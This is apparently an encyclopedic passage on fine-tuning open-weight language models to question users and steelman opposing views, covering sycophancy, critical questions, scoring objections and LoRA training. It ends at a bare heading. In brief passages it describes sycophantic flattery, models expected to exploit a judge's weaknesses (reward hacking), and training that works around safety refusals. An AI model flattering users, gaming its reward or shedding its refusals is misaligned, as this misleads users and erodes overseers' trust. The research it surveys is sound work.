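# Open-weight models fine-tuned to question and steelman: their use for reasoning and their risks

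## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Most chatbots tend to agree with their users. Some researchers, funders and independent developers want a model that deliberately questions its user's claims and makes the strongest case against them, so that the user can find the weak points in a plan or an opinion before relying on it. The fullest version of the proposal is to take a model that anyone can download and train it further for this one job.

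*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) includes an exchange from the rude end of the range. A user describes a plan for an overnight art exhibition about dreams, where visitors would explore their unconscious with the help of foods, sounds and lights. The researchers had named the model "Debbie Downer" and told it to belittle and criticise whatever the user wrote. It dismissed the exhibition as an idea "that's been done to death", asked whether the organiser meant to serve dream-inducing tea, and added that people want art and not pseudo-science. Beneath the sneering are two objections worth checking, although the model offered no evidence for either: similar exhibitions may already exist, and visitors may dislike the sleep-science elements.

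### The terms

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine what text it produces. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. A closed, or proprietary, model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a paid API.

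The two main ways to make either kind of model argue are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means writing instructions that the model receives together with the user's message. It doesn't change the weights, and its effect lasts only while the instructions stay in the conversation. Debbie Downer was a prompt of a few lines. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, which changes its behaviour more durably. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *MonadGPT*, describes an open model that someone fine-tuned on 11,000 early modern texts so that it answered questions in the style of the seventeenth century and with the references of that time. A developer who wants disagreement would use examples of good objections instead. A challenging model is any language model that someone has prompted or fine-tuned to question users'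 claims and offer counterarguments.

A steelman is the strongest version of a view one does not hold, as judged by the person constructing it, so someone who holds the view may not recognise it. The word is a play on "straw man", a weak, easily refuted version of an opponent's view.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a position, whatever they believe about it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where the *advocatus diaboli* argued against candidates for sainthood, and companies later adopted the role for big decisions. Cai and colleagues also cite an older precedent, the court officials of imperial China whose duty was to point out the emperor's mistakes. Devil's advocacy overlaps with steelmanning, but a devil's advocate can use poor arguments, and a person can steelman a view without opposing anyone.

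Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm users' views or actions when this is not warranted. Cai and colleagues trace it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like those rated highly. People tend to rate an answer by how it feels in the moment, so the method can reward comfort over long-term benefit. Companies also gain when users enjoy themselves and come back. Whether sycophancy harms users is an empirical question, but the suspicion that it does motivates nearly all writing in favour of models that challenge them.

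### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal seems to have no founding text. It draws on several sources that describe agreeable machines as a problem but propose quite different remedies.

*Antagonistic AI* is the most developed of them. Cai and colleagues examine systems that are disagreeable, critical or rude, and ask when such behaviour might benefit the user. They distinguish three types of antagonism. In the adversarial type, the system plays against the user in a zero-sum game. In the argumentative type, it opposes the user's beliefs, values or ideas. In the personal type, it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. A tool for reasoning needs only the argumentative type. The exhibition exchange shows how easily a prompt for one type can also produce another.

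The essay draws on the researchers' experiments with prompting models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and on a two-hour workshop in which 17 participants designed imaginary products. One team sketched an assistant that starts an argument with users who are about to overspend on food delivery. From this work, Cai and colleagues list possible benefits, including resilience to criticism and stronger ideas, and set three conditions for responsible use. Users must consent and be able to stop at any time, and consent to harsh criticism of an idea does not extend to attacks on the user's identity. Designers must attend to context, because harshness that helps someone one day may hurt them the next. They must also frame the tool so that users know what it is doing and why.

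The researchers have only anecdotes to suggest that antagonism works, and they do not claim otherwise. One of them found that Debbie Downer improved brainstorming sessions and kept using it at work. They also gave GPT-4 a full draft of the essay and asked for the harshest criticism it could produce. It objected that they took the ethics too lightly and had no empirical evidence of benefits. They were defensive at first but then revised the essay. This is a fair example of a useful challenge, although the evidence is still missing. Llama 2, however, told one of the researchers that quitting smoking was a stupid idea. A model instructed to oppose whatever it receives will oppose good plans as readily as bad ones, so the user has to be able to tell them apart.

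*Steelman Repository and Chatbot, Request for Contributions/Feedback*, a short note by Hopkins on the rationality and AI discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that volunteers collect the best arguments from all sides of controversial issues, such as whether to build more nuclear power plants or decriminalise certain drugs. A chatbot called the Steelman would then use the collection to challenge its user's beliefs. This is retrieval, in which software supplies stored material to the model as context, so nobody has to retrain the model. The quality of the challenge would depend heavily on the collection, which critics could read and correct, as they cannot with arguments that a model composes on the spot. But the Steelman would have little to draw on for a private decision, such as whether to move to Lisbon, because the collection would not include arguments about one person's circumstances.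 Hopkins hopes that discussing one's beliefs with such a tool would become a norm and give people more realistic, empathetic and nuanced opinions.

In May 2025, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, and the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that funds technologists with philosophical interests, offered $1 million in cash and computing credits for open-source AI projects that promote truth-seeking. According to FIRE (2025), a typical award is between $1,000 and $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a working prototype. One project the funders suggested, an AI challenger that "pokes holes in your assumptions and coaches you forward", is nearly the same as the proposal.

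The funders also say they want software to reflect Socratic inquiry and "Mill's Trident", a label for John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that people always gain from hearing dissent. If they are wrong, the dissenter can correct them. If they are partly right, the dissenter may hold the missing part. If they are wholly right, they still need to defend their beliefs, because otherwise they forget the reasons for them. This is probably the best general argument for a model that challenges its users, since it applies even when the model is wrong, as long as the user engages with the objection and answers it. Mill also thought that people should hear the other side from those who really believe it, so a model that argues on command may be a poor substitute.

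Three of the 27 winning projects from August 2025 come close to the idea. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* (2025) describes each in one line. Argument Debugger, by the Harvard computer scientist Nada Amin, finds gaps in reasoning and suggests repairs. Socratic Mirror, by the software engineer Zhongying Qiao, is a "thought partner" that questions its user. BotBicker, by Bob Devereux, is a tournament in which models argue and people judge. An early version of BotBicker gave two proprietary models randomly assigned sides of a proposition and had the user vote before and after reading, so it relied on prompting. The institute does not say whether the builders of the other two planned to fine-tune a model. The clearest case of training in that cohort is Martingale Training, by the alignment researcher Tianyi Alex Qiu, which uses reinforcement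 learning to produce models that avoid "belief lock-in". That aim is related to training a model to challenge its user's reasoning, but quite different from it.

A second cohort added Socratic Trident, an AI that is meant to be both adversarial and auditable, and Proposit, an app that encourages people to question themselves while they build an argument. It also included a more practical project by the psychologist Steve Rathje, which Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes as an AI system that is "both non-sycophantic and enjoyable". Enjoyment matters because people may stop using an AI that challenges them, and then they learn nothing from it.

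The 2026 cohort comes closer still, though the proposal's elements are split between two projects. Cosmos Institute lists Looks Like Montaigne, by Natalie Hogg in Cambridge, an open-weight model fine-tuned on "self-questioning, deliberately inconclusive prose". It also lists Interlocutor, by Adam Gjesdal, a conversational AI that steelmans opposing views and audits its own bias, but the listing doesn't mention fine-tuning. A third project, Training LLMs for Human Insight, would reward a model when its user's understanding improves, which is perhaps the most direct way to train for what supporters of the proposal want.

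These grants pay for prototypes, and a few thousand dollars will rarely also cover a proper trial with human users. The results that Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* highlights are mostly start-ups, papers and further research posts. One grantee, whose tool turns the hidden choices in an AI's answer into adjustable controls, is now working on a study of how it affects people's autonomy.

### Why open weights

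A user can quickly prompt a commercial chatbot to play devil's advocate, so an open-weight model has to offer other advantages to justify the extra work. Privacy is probably the strongest. The claims that people most need to test, such as doubts about a marriage or an unpopular political opinion, are often the ones they least want stored on a company's server. A model that runs on the user's own computer doesn't have to send them anywhere.

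The closest early case of the full proposal is *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned two small Llama 2 models to ask probing questions and added a prompt that cast the model as a Socratic philosopher. They ran the result on an ordinary Apple laptop to protect students' privacy and to reach students without a constant internet connection. In their sample dialogue, another language model plays a learner who asks for help with the question of whether knowledge requires replicability. The tutor asks how the learner can tell something new from something old that has merely been reproduced, and later criticizes the learner for assuming a lot and arguing in a circle. Because the learner was not a real student, the dialogue doesn't show what a student would get from such a tutor.

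Open weights also let researchers inspect a model for political slant, although they can't detect it just by reading the weights. They can present the same claims to the model from the left and from the right, compare the fine-tuned model with the original, examine its internal activations as it answers, and repeat these tests a year later on the same weights. With a proprietary model, they can do only the first of these, and only while the provider keeps the model available.

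Open weights also make users less dependent on the provider. A provider can retrain or retire a hosted model at any time, so a prompt that once drew objections may later draw encouragement, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. The copy is also free of the provider's rules, which some users see as an advantage. Cai and colleagues note that people frustrated by cautious commercial models had begun turning to open "uncensored" ones.

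These models can also be cheap to make and use. Favero and colleagues used 600 annotated examples, a single rented graphics processor and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which lowers the cost of fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Individual developers have since published their own devil's-advocate fine-tunes, including *gemma-2-9b-devils-advocate*, which shabul trained on a single MacBook. Users who run a model on their own machine pay no fee per question.

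Most of these are reasons to prefer open weights, and they apply equally to an open model that has only been given a good prompt, so fine-tuning needs a separate justification. The usual hope is that a fine-tuned model will keep questioning the user through a long conversation, where a prompted one would go back to agreeing. That is plausible, but Cglowacki, who presents a Llama fine-tune "designed to disagree" in *Elenky*, concedes that much of its conversational ability probably comes from the original model and that it may stop behaving like a debating partner without a suitable prompt.

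Using an open-weight model means giving up some capability. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and at six to seven months for cybersecurity (October 2026). The gap may also be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks on which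 closed-model companies have built their business.

Those are the largest open models, and few people could run one at home. An older Epoch AI analysis, from August 2025, is more relevant to private use. It found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. By November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, on a laptop. That model is several generations newer than the Llama 2 models Favero and colleagues used, so their tutor's occasional mistakes are a poor guide to what a laptop can do now. None of these comparisons measures how well a model finds the flaw in someone's argument, so how much a few months' lag matters for this use is a guess. It probably matters little for everyday plans and more for technical claims, where a weaker model may miss the real objection and raise a false one just as confidently.

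The case for building such a tool depends on two remaining questions. The first is whether arguing with a challenging model helps people decide better, hold their opinions for better reasons and understand their opponents more fairly, or just annoys them or persuades them of something false. The second is how else the model could be used. A model that can find the best argument against any claim can also supply arguments to someone who wants to change other people's minds, and once its weights are public, no one, including its maker, can take them back.

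## What a useful challenge contains

A model can challenge a claim in four ways that people easily confuse. It can ask a critical question, which targets one weak point of the argument. It can offer a rebuttal, which gives reasons to think the claim is false. It can steelman the opposing view. Or it can state the opposing view as its holders would, the skill an ideological Turing test measures. The table shows one response of each kind to a user who writes, "Remote work is strictly better for productivity than office work."

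| Response | Applied to the claim | It succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Critical question | "How did you measure productivity, and did the people who worked from home choose to?" | the answer could change how well the user's evidence supports the claim |
| Rebuttal | "'Strictly' allows no exceptions, and someone who shares a one-room flat with two toddlers gets less done at home." | the reasons are true and count against the claim |
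| Steelman | "Individual output is easy to count, and it may well rise at home. But offices help with things that firms count late or never, such as training new staff, so a firm could gain for a year and lose over five." | it is the best case for offices that the model can construct |
| Statement as holders would put it | "I learned this job by listening to the person at the next desk. On a screen I can't see who is stuck. And a team should be people who actually know each other." | people who prefer offices accept it as their own view |

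The question makes no claims, so it works even when the model knows nothing about the user's workplace. The rebuttal is correct, but the user can delete the word "strictly" and keep nearly all of their original view. The steelman is harder to dismiss because the model grants the user's best evidence and then explains why it may mislead. The last response ends with a sentence that has little to do with productivity. Someone building a steelman would cut it as irrelevant, yet it may state the main reason some people want everyone back in the office.

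A model can also steelman the user's claim before attacking it. The stronger version might be that experienced staff whose work needs long stretches of concentration usually get more done at home. An objection to that version is more useful than the one about toddlers, because the user can't answer it just by changing a word.

### Where critical questions come from

Argumentation theory offers a way to find questions more specific than "How do you know?", which anyone can ask about any claim. It starts from the parts of an argument, and the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished six of these in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Suppose the user's evidence is that their support team closed 20% more tickets in the year after it left the office.

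- The claim is the conclusion, that remote work is better for productivity.
- The data are the facts that the user offers for it, here the 20% rise.
- The warrant is the rule that takes the user from the data to the claim. Here it is roughly that if a team closes more tickets after moving home, the move has made it more productive.
- The backing is the support for the warrant, such as records from earlier years in which teams that closed more tickets also had more satisfied customers.
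- The qualifier says how strongly the claim follows. "Probably" and "usually" are qualifiers, and so is "strictly".
- The rebuttal is a condition under which the warrant fails, for example if the tickets got easier that year.

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is narrower than the rebuttal in the table. It is an exception to the rule, and a careful arguer will state it before an opponent does.

People usually leave the warrant unstated, and often they haven't noticed that they rely on one, so it is the most promising place to look for a question. Later theorists, above all the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, which they call schemes, and attached a short list of critical questions to each. A scheme is in effect a type of warrant, and its questions cover the usual ways that type fails. The ticket argument follows the scheme called argument from correlation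 to cause. Its standard questions are whether the correlation is real, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor explains both. For the support team, that means asking whether teams that stayed in the office also closed more tickets, and whether new software arrived in the same month. If the user had quoted a famous chief executive instead, the scheme would be argument from expert opinion, and the questions would concern her expertise in this field, what exactly she said, her honesty, her evidence, and whether other experts agree.

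Walton treats such arguments as acceptable for the time being. An apt question suspends the argument until its proponent answers, but some questions have this effect only if the questioner has grounds for asking them. If the bare question "Isn't your expert biased?" were enough, anyone could stall any argument without giving a reason. This matters for a model that can produce endless questions. If it asks a user ten standard questions about the ticket count, the user has a lot of work to do, and perhaps only one question was worth asking. The schemes list what could be wrong with an argument of a given kind, but the model needs knowledge of support teams, or an answer from the user, to identify what probably is wrong with this one.

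### Steelman or ideological Turing test

People have long argued, mostly on LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum, about the difference between the last two rows of the table. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a post for Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman had claimed that his own side reached its views by paying attention while the other side was dogmatic. Multicore's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes the procedure. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. Caplan also thought that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it.

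Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues against steelmanning as a general habit. He says that what another person believes is a factual question, so replacing their belief with a more plausible one gives the wrong answer and makes it harder to notice when they are mistaken. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who goes further and says that a steelman is usually weaker than the original. Bensinger would rather people aim to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, which for him means describing the substance of a view correctly, not necessarily imitating its jargon. He would keep steelmanning as a niche tool for thinking of new ideas.

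In *In favor of steelmanning*, Addison (2023) argues that the steelmanner decides which version of an argument is strongest, because the purpose is to improve the steelmanner's own beliefs. He compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone else's idea. In his example, a friend advises a sad person to get a dog. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which leaves the person cold, but also mentions that a dog lies next to you and makes the house feel less empty. From this, the person concludes that they should get a cat. That conclusion misrepresents the friend's view but makes good use of the friend's advice.

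*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a January 2024 reply to Bensinger, defends the same position with a different argument. Its author can't pass the test for believers in extrasensory perception and doesn't much mind, because there are already strong reasons to doubt that it exists and time is short. He also argues that critics shouldn't have to pass a test before pointing out an error, since that would make it harder to hear about errors. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version exposes a real weakness, a person who wants the truth will repair it, as programmers often do when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own.

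The best objection to this came in the comments under the reply. A person may hold a view for five reasons but mention only two, because one seems too obvious to state and the others are too subtle for a short post. A reader who half understands those two and tries to improve them can easily produce a weaker argument than the one the person had in mind, without knowing it. The reply's author accepts that someone who doesn't understand a view at all should say so and not attempt a steelman, but thinks ordinary reading comprehension is usually enough.

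Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often the other side knows something that its stated arguments leave out. This is unlikely for extrasensory perception but probably fairly common for remote work, where a manager who has run both remote and in-person teams may have good reasons that she has never put into words.

Improving a bad argument can also be unfair to the people who have already criticised it, as the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey argue in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). In their example, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly thought that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor with a much better claim, that tax rates were far lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. Readers who took this for Cantor's position would conclude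 that Stahl had got her facts wrong. Aikin and Casey call such a repair an "iron man". They think it is often helpful, for instance when a teacher shows a student how to improve a clumsy remark, but that it can also encourage people to keep making them. A chatbot that silently improves whatever its user types may have both effects.

The steelman is the better standard for reasoning about a claim, while the ideological Turing test is better for empathy. Someone deciding whether their own team should work from home needs to know whether offices help, and an argument that no office enthusiast has ever made could still be correct. But when that person negotiates with a manager who wants everybody back because the team have become strangers, a brilliant argument about long-run training costs is of little use. *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test* makes nearly the same distinction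 and treats the test as a way to build empathy and trust. An accurate description of an opponent's view is only part of empathy, though, and experiments are needed to show whether it changes how people feel about their opponents.

A user can at least partly judge whether a steelman is a good argument, but usually can't judge whether a statement of a view would satisfy the people who hold it, because the user doesn't hold it. A model that presents its own best argument for offices as "what managers think" can therefore mislead a user who has no way to notice. Addison advises people to say whether they are offering a steelman or a statement that holders of the view would accept, and a model that challenges users should do so too.

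### What the user can learn from an objection

Suppose that 40% of the claims a user brings to a model are wrong. If the model objects to everything, the user can predict every objection, and a claim still has a 40% chance of being wrong after the model objects to it. At least one published fine-tune is advertised on its model card (the description that accompanies a model) as never agreeing.

Now suppose that the model objects to 80% of wrong claims and 30% of right ones. Out of 100 claims, 40 are wrong and the model objects to 32 of them. The other 60 are right, and it objects to 18. That makes 50 objections, of which 32 are deserved, so an objection raises the chance that the claim is wrong to 64%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

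P(wrong | objection) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64.

The lack of a challenge is also evidence that a claim is right. The model leaves 8 of the wrong claims and 42 of the right ones unchallenged, so the chance that an unchallenged claim is wrong falls to 16%.

The usefulness of an objection depends on the ratio between the two rates of objection, here 80 to 30. A harsher model that objects to 95% of wrong claims and 85% of right ones catches more errors, but its objections raise the probability that a claim is wrong only from 40% to about 43%. Its rare silences would still be useful, because they lower that probability to about 18%. Training a model to disagree as often as possible pushes both rates towards 100%, which makes its objections and its silences uninformative.

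That calculation considers only the fact that the model objected, but users also get to read the objection. A defence lawyer always argues for acquittal, so the jury learns nothing from the fact that she does, but it may learn a lot from the alibi she presents. A model that always objects might point out that the user counted December's tickets twice. The user can check this, and if it's true, it doesn't matter how often the model objects to other things. And if a capable model has searched hard for the best case against a plan and found only a weak one, the plan probably has no glaring fault.

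The reply holds only as far as the user can tell good objections from bad ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) give a detailed way to judge this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They rate an objection's centrality, which is how much the position would suffer if the claims the objection attacks were false, and its strength, which is how well it refutes those claims. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is roughly the proportion by which a reader who had found the position convincing should lower their confidence. When the position is an argument, the product applies to the change in confidence that the argument produced. If the ticket figures had moved a user from 50% to 80% confidence in remote work, an objection with a product of 0.5 should take them back to about 65%.

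An objection that would fit any position, such as the complaint that the position doesn't justify its claims, generally scores zero. Like a model that always objects, it can't help anyone distinguish between claims. Neither a confident tone nor an appeal to authority raises the strength score. The toddler rebuttal scores well on strength, but its centrality depends on whether the user meant "strictly". If they only meant "usually", its centrality is close to zero.

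### Scoring objections and even-handedness

Cooper and colleagues also score whether the objection's statements are true, whether its meaning is clear, how much of it is padding, whether it sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall. One of their examples shows why the scoring is difficult. The position is a playful argument that people can derive moral conclusions from facts alone. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds decisive, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a proprietary model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The experts gave nearly full marks to a different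 objection, that the "ought" is hidden in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

The experts don't always agree either. One proposal was that the state should force every residential district to match the country's ethnic mix, and one objection to it was that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts' overall scores for this objection ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether someone making the proposal would already have considered it. The same problem arises with every user of a model that raises objections, because an objection is of no use to someone who has already weighed it.

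By August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on this test, because the human ratings are noisy. The index combines it with two other tests. The best model that month, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. These scores measure how well models judge objections, and the researchers hope to add a measure of how well models write them.

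*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model and an earlier relative of the one Willison ran on a laptop, on the ratings. The resulting judge reads a position and an objection and outputs a rating from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. The researchers tested how often it ranked two unseen objections to the same position in the wrong order. They counted an error more heavily when the human scores were further apart. Across five divisions of the data, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger proprietary model. Longer training on one of the five cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

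Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections, especially those written by other models. In one test set, experts had given 58 model-written objections a score of 0.1 or less. The untrained Qwen gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally bad objections by humans. After training, it rated none from either group that high. Using an off-the-shelf model to grade another model's challenges is therefore risky, since the grader may be rewarding fluency. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers had the objections reworded, so it had learned more than to mark down certain phrases. The researchers would like to use such a judge as a reward model, but they expect the models they train with it to learn to exploit its weaknesses.

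The judge has other gaps for a tool that helps people reason. The ratings come mainly from one person, Emery Cooper, and the subjects lean towards philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with some politics but few everyday decisions. When a factual claim is hard to check, the rubric lets raters use their own uninformed estimate. That is reasonable for arguments about free will but risky for remote work, where an objection could rest on a study that doesn't exist. The rubric also undervalues critical questions. An objection that only says a claim lacks support gets a low strength score unless the claim is obviously doubtful, even though a user who finds they can't say how they measured productivity has learned something important. The rubric also doesn't record whether people who hold the opposing view would recognise the objection as theirs.

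That last aim appears in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which says that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test. The test Anthropic ran instead measures whether a model gives opposing political sides similar help. Six models received 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, mostly American ones. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, for example an argument for the Democratic health policy and one for the Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the six models, judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model in the comparison, scored 66%. The method is now more interesting than the ranking, because developers have since replaced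 most of these models, and some ran with their usual system prompts while others had none.

Llama's score also depends on the grader. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge, the even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only remarked that the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude marked such pairs down. Claude's grading seems closer to what a user of a challenging model would want, because the test should catch a vague answer to one side.

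A high score shows that a model treats both sides alike, but two equally shallow essays would earn one. So would two equally polished essays on a question where the evidence clearly favours one side. Anthropic also reports how often models mentioned opposing views, which ranged from 31% to 46% among the four that did so most. This measure counts counterarguments without weighing them, so a model that always objects would score well. Each test covers one answer to one request, so it can't show whether a model would keep questioning a user who pushed back. Anthropic may not want Claude to do so, since one of the character traits on which it has trained Claude since 2024 includes the words "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

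Testing whether a model can state a view as its holders would requires asking the holders. Caplan's chat room would work for this if the vote on who sounds genuine were replaced. Language models are very good at imitating how a group talks, so the vote would overrate them. People who prefer offices, for example, should instead read the model's account of their reasons and mark what is wrong or missing.

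## How an open-weight model is trained to challenge

A developer can turn the standards for a good objection into examples for a model to imitate, pairs of better and worse replies, or a score that the model is trained to increase. Developers usually choose an open-weight model, collect example conversations, train the model to imitate them, refine it with comparisons or rewards, and then test the result. Hobbyists often stop after the imitation step, which can run on a good laptop. The devil's-advocate version of Gemma 2 9B by shabul is a convenient example because its model card gives most of the settings.

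### The starting model

Developers release many open-weight models as both a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer questions and follow requests. Most people start from the instruction-tuned version, as shabul did, because a base model doesn't reliably hold a conversation.

Instruction tuning can also make a model give in more easily. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave models a position to defend on a public question, then sent a user message that disagreed without giving a reason. After one message, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B still held its position in 94% of the conversations it had started on the assigned side, compared with 45% for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 71% and 15%. The gap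 was small for Gemma 2 9B, at 92% and 86%, and for the largest Qwen the tuned version was steadier.

Size also made a big difference. When the user kept disagreeing, the instruction-tuned Qwen with 7 billion parameters held out for an average of 0.83 turns out of five, and the one with 72 billion held out for 4.90. Someone who picks a small model to run at home may therefore get one that yields quickly, at least among models of that generation.

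A fine-tuned model also inherits its starting model's tendency to refuse some requests. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted small open models to argue assigned sides of debate topics, but the models sometimes refused, which the researchers attribute to safety training. They got around this by training on examples in which a model first reasons about its assigned side and then argues for it. A model meant to challenge may need similar training, but this can also weaken refusals its developer wants to keep.

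### Example conversations

The examples can come from people or from other models. Favero and colleagues took their 600 examples from SocratiQ, a collection of about 110,000 questions from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, each paired with the text that prompted it. People post opinions there that they accept may be flawed, and others try to change their minds. Crowdworkers had labelled each of the 600 questions by type, for example as a request for clarification or a question about an assumption, the evidence, the consequences or another viewpoint. In training, the model receives a passage and a type and learns to write a question of that type, so a developer could later ask it only for questions about assumptions.

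This source suits the purpose unusually well because the questioners were responding to a real argument by someone who had invited criticism. But people on Reddit also ask rhetorical and irrelevant questions, and SocratiQ has a category for these, with the example "Who wouldn't want to be rich?"

Synthetic examples, which another model writes, are quicker to produce. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a proprietary model, write structured arguments on 100 debate topics. Shabul's model was trained on a synthetic collection of controversial topics and counter-arguments, and the model card doesn't identify the model that wrote it. But synthetic objections are fluent even when they are weak, and an off-the-shelf model is bad at filtering out the weak ones, as Cooper and colleagues found with their untrained Qwen.

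### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. It reads the user's message x and predicts the example reply y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model gives the example reply. Suppose a reply begins "That overlooks", and the model gives this opening a probability of only 5% because its own replies usually begin with praise. The opening then adds about 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 50%, the opening adds about 0.7.

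Adjusting every weight in a model of this size takes much more memory than a laptop has. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a square matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, the width of Gemma 2 9B's internal representations, and the rank r is 8, then B has 3,584 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 3,584 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but training adjusts only the 57,344 numbers in B and A instead of the roughly 12.8 million in W. B normally starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. With shabul's α of 16 and rank of 8, the product BA is multiplied by 2. Favero and colleagues used the same α with a rank of 64, so their product is multiplied by 0.25.

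A correction of rank 8 achieves this saving but can respond to only eight combinations of the matrix's inputs. That is probably enough for a habit such as opening with an objection.

To save more memory, shabul used a copy of Gemma that stores most weights in 4 bits each. Its nine billion weights then take up about 4.5 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for training on a MacBook Pro with 24 gigabytes of memory. The training ran for 600 steps, with one example of at most 512 tokens per step. That makes at most 307,200 tokens, roughly the length of *Moby-Dick*. This is too little text to teach a model much about any subject, so the knowledge behind its objections comes almost entirely from the original Gemma.

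### What "never agree" teaches

The card describes the model as "specifically instructed never to agree with your premise". The card's recommended prompt includes this instruction, along with one to present strong counter-arguments. The training data are consistent with these instructions, since they pair topics with counter-arguments.

If every example reply is an objection, the model can reduce its loss by learning to object to any premise. The loss doesn't reward it for first checking whether the premise is true, because no example shows how to reply when it is. This does limited harm on controversial topics, where there is nearly always something to say for the other side. But if a user writes, "My rent takes half my salary, so I can't afford a second car," a model trained this way has to object, even if it must invent a flaw. Users also can't tell which of their claims are weak if the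 model objects to all of them.

The card's sample reply shows a related problem. The user claims that social media has done more harm than good for human connection, and the model answers that someone with a niche interest in a remote village used to be isolated and can now find a community. That is a good objection, but the model then tells the user that the flaw in their logic is "equating 'depth' with 'proximity'", although the user mentioned neither. A model that has learned to announce a flaw every time will sometimes criticize the user for something they didn't say.

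The remedy is mostly to choose different training examples. A developer could include well-supported claims, paired with replies that call the claim well supported, name the evidence that would change that verdict, and end there. The proportion of such claims also matters, because the model will learn from it how often to object.

Longer examples would also help. A limit of 512 tokens leaves room for the prompt, a premise and one reply of a few hundred words, but hardly any for the user to answer the objection and the model to accept that answer or explain why it fails. Examples this short can't teach a model to persist, which is the usual reason for fine-tuning.

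### Preference training

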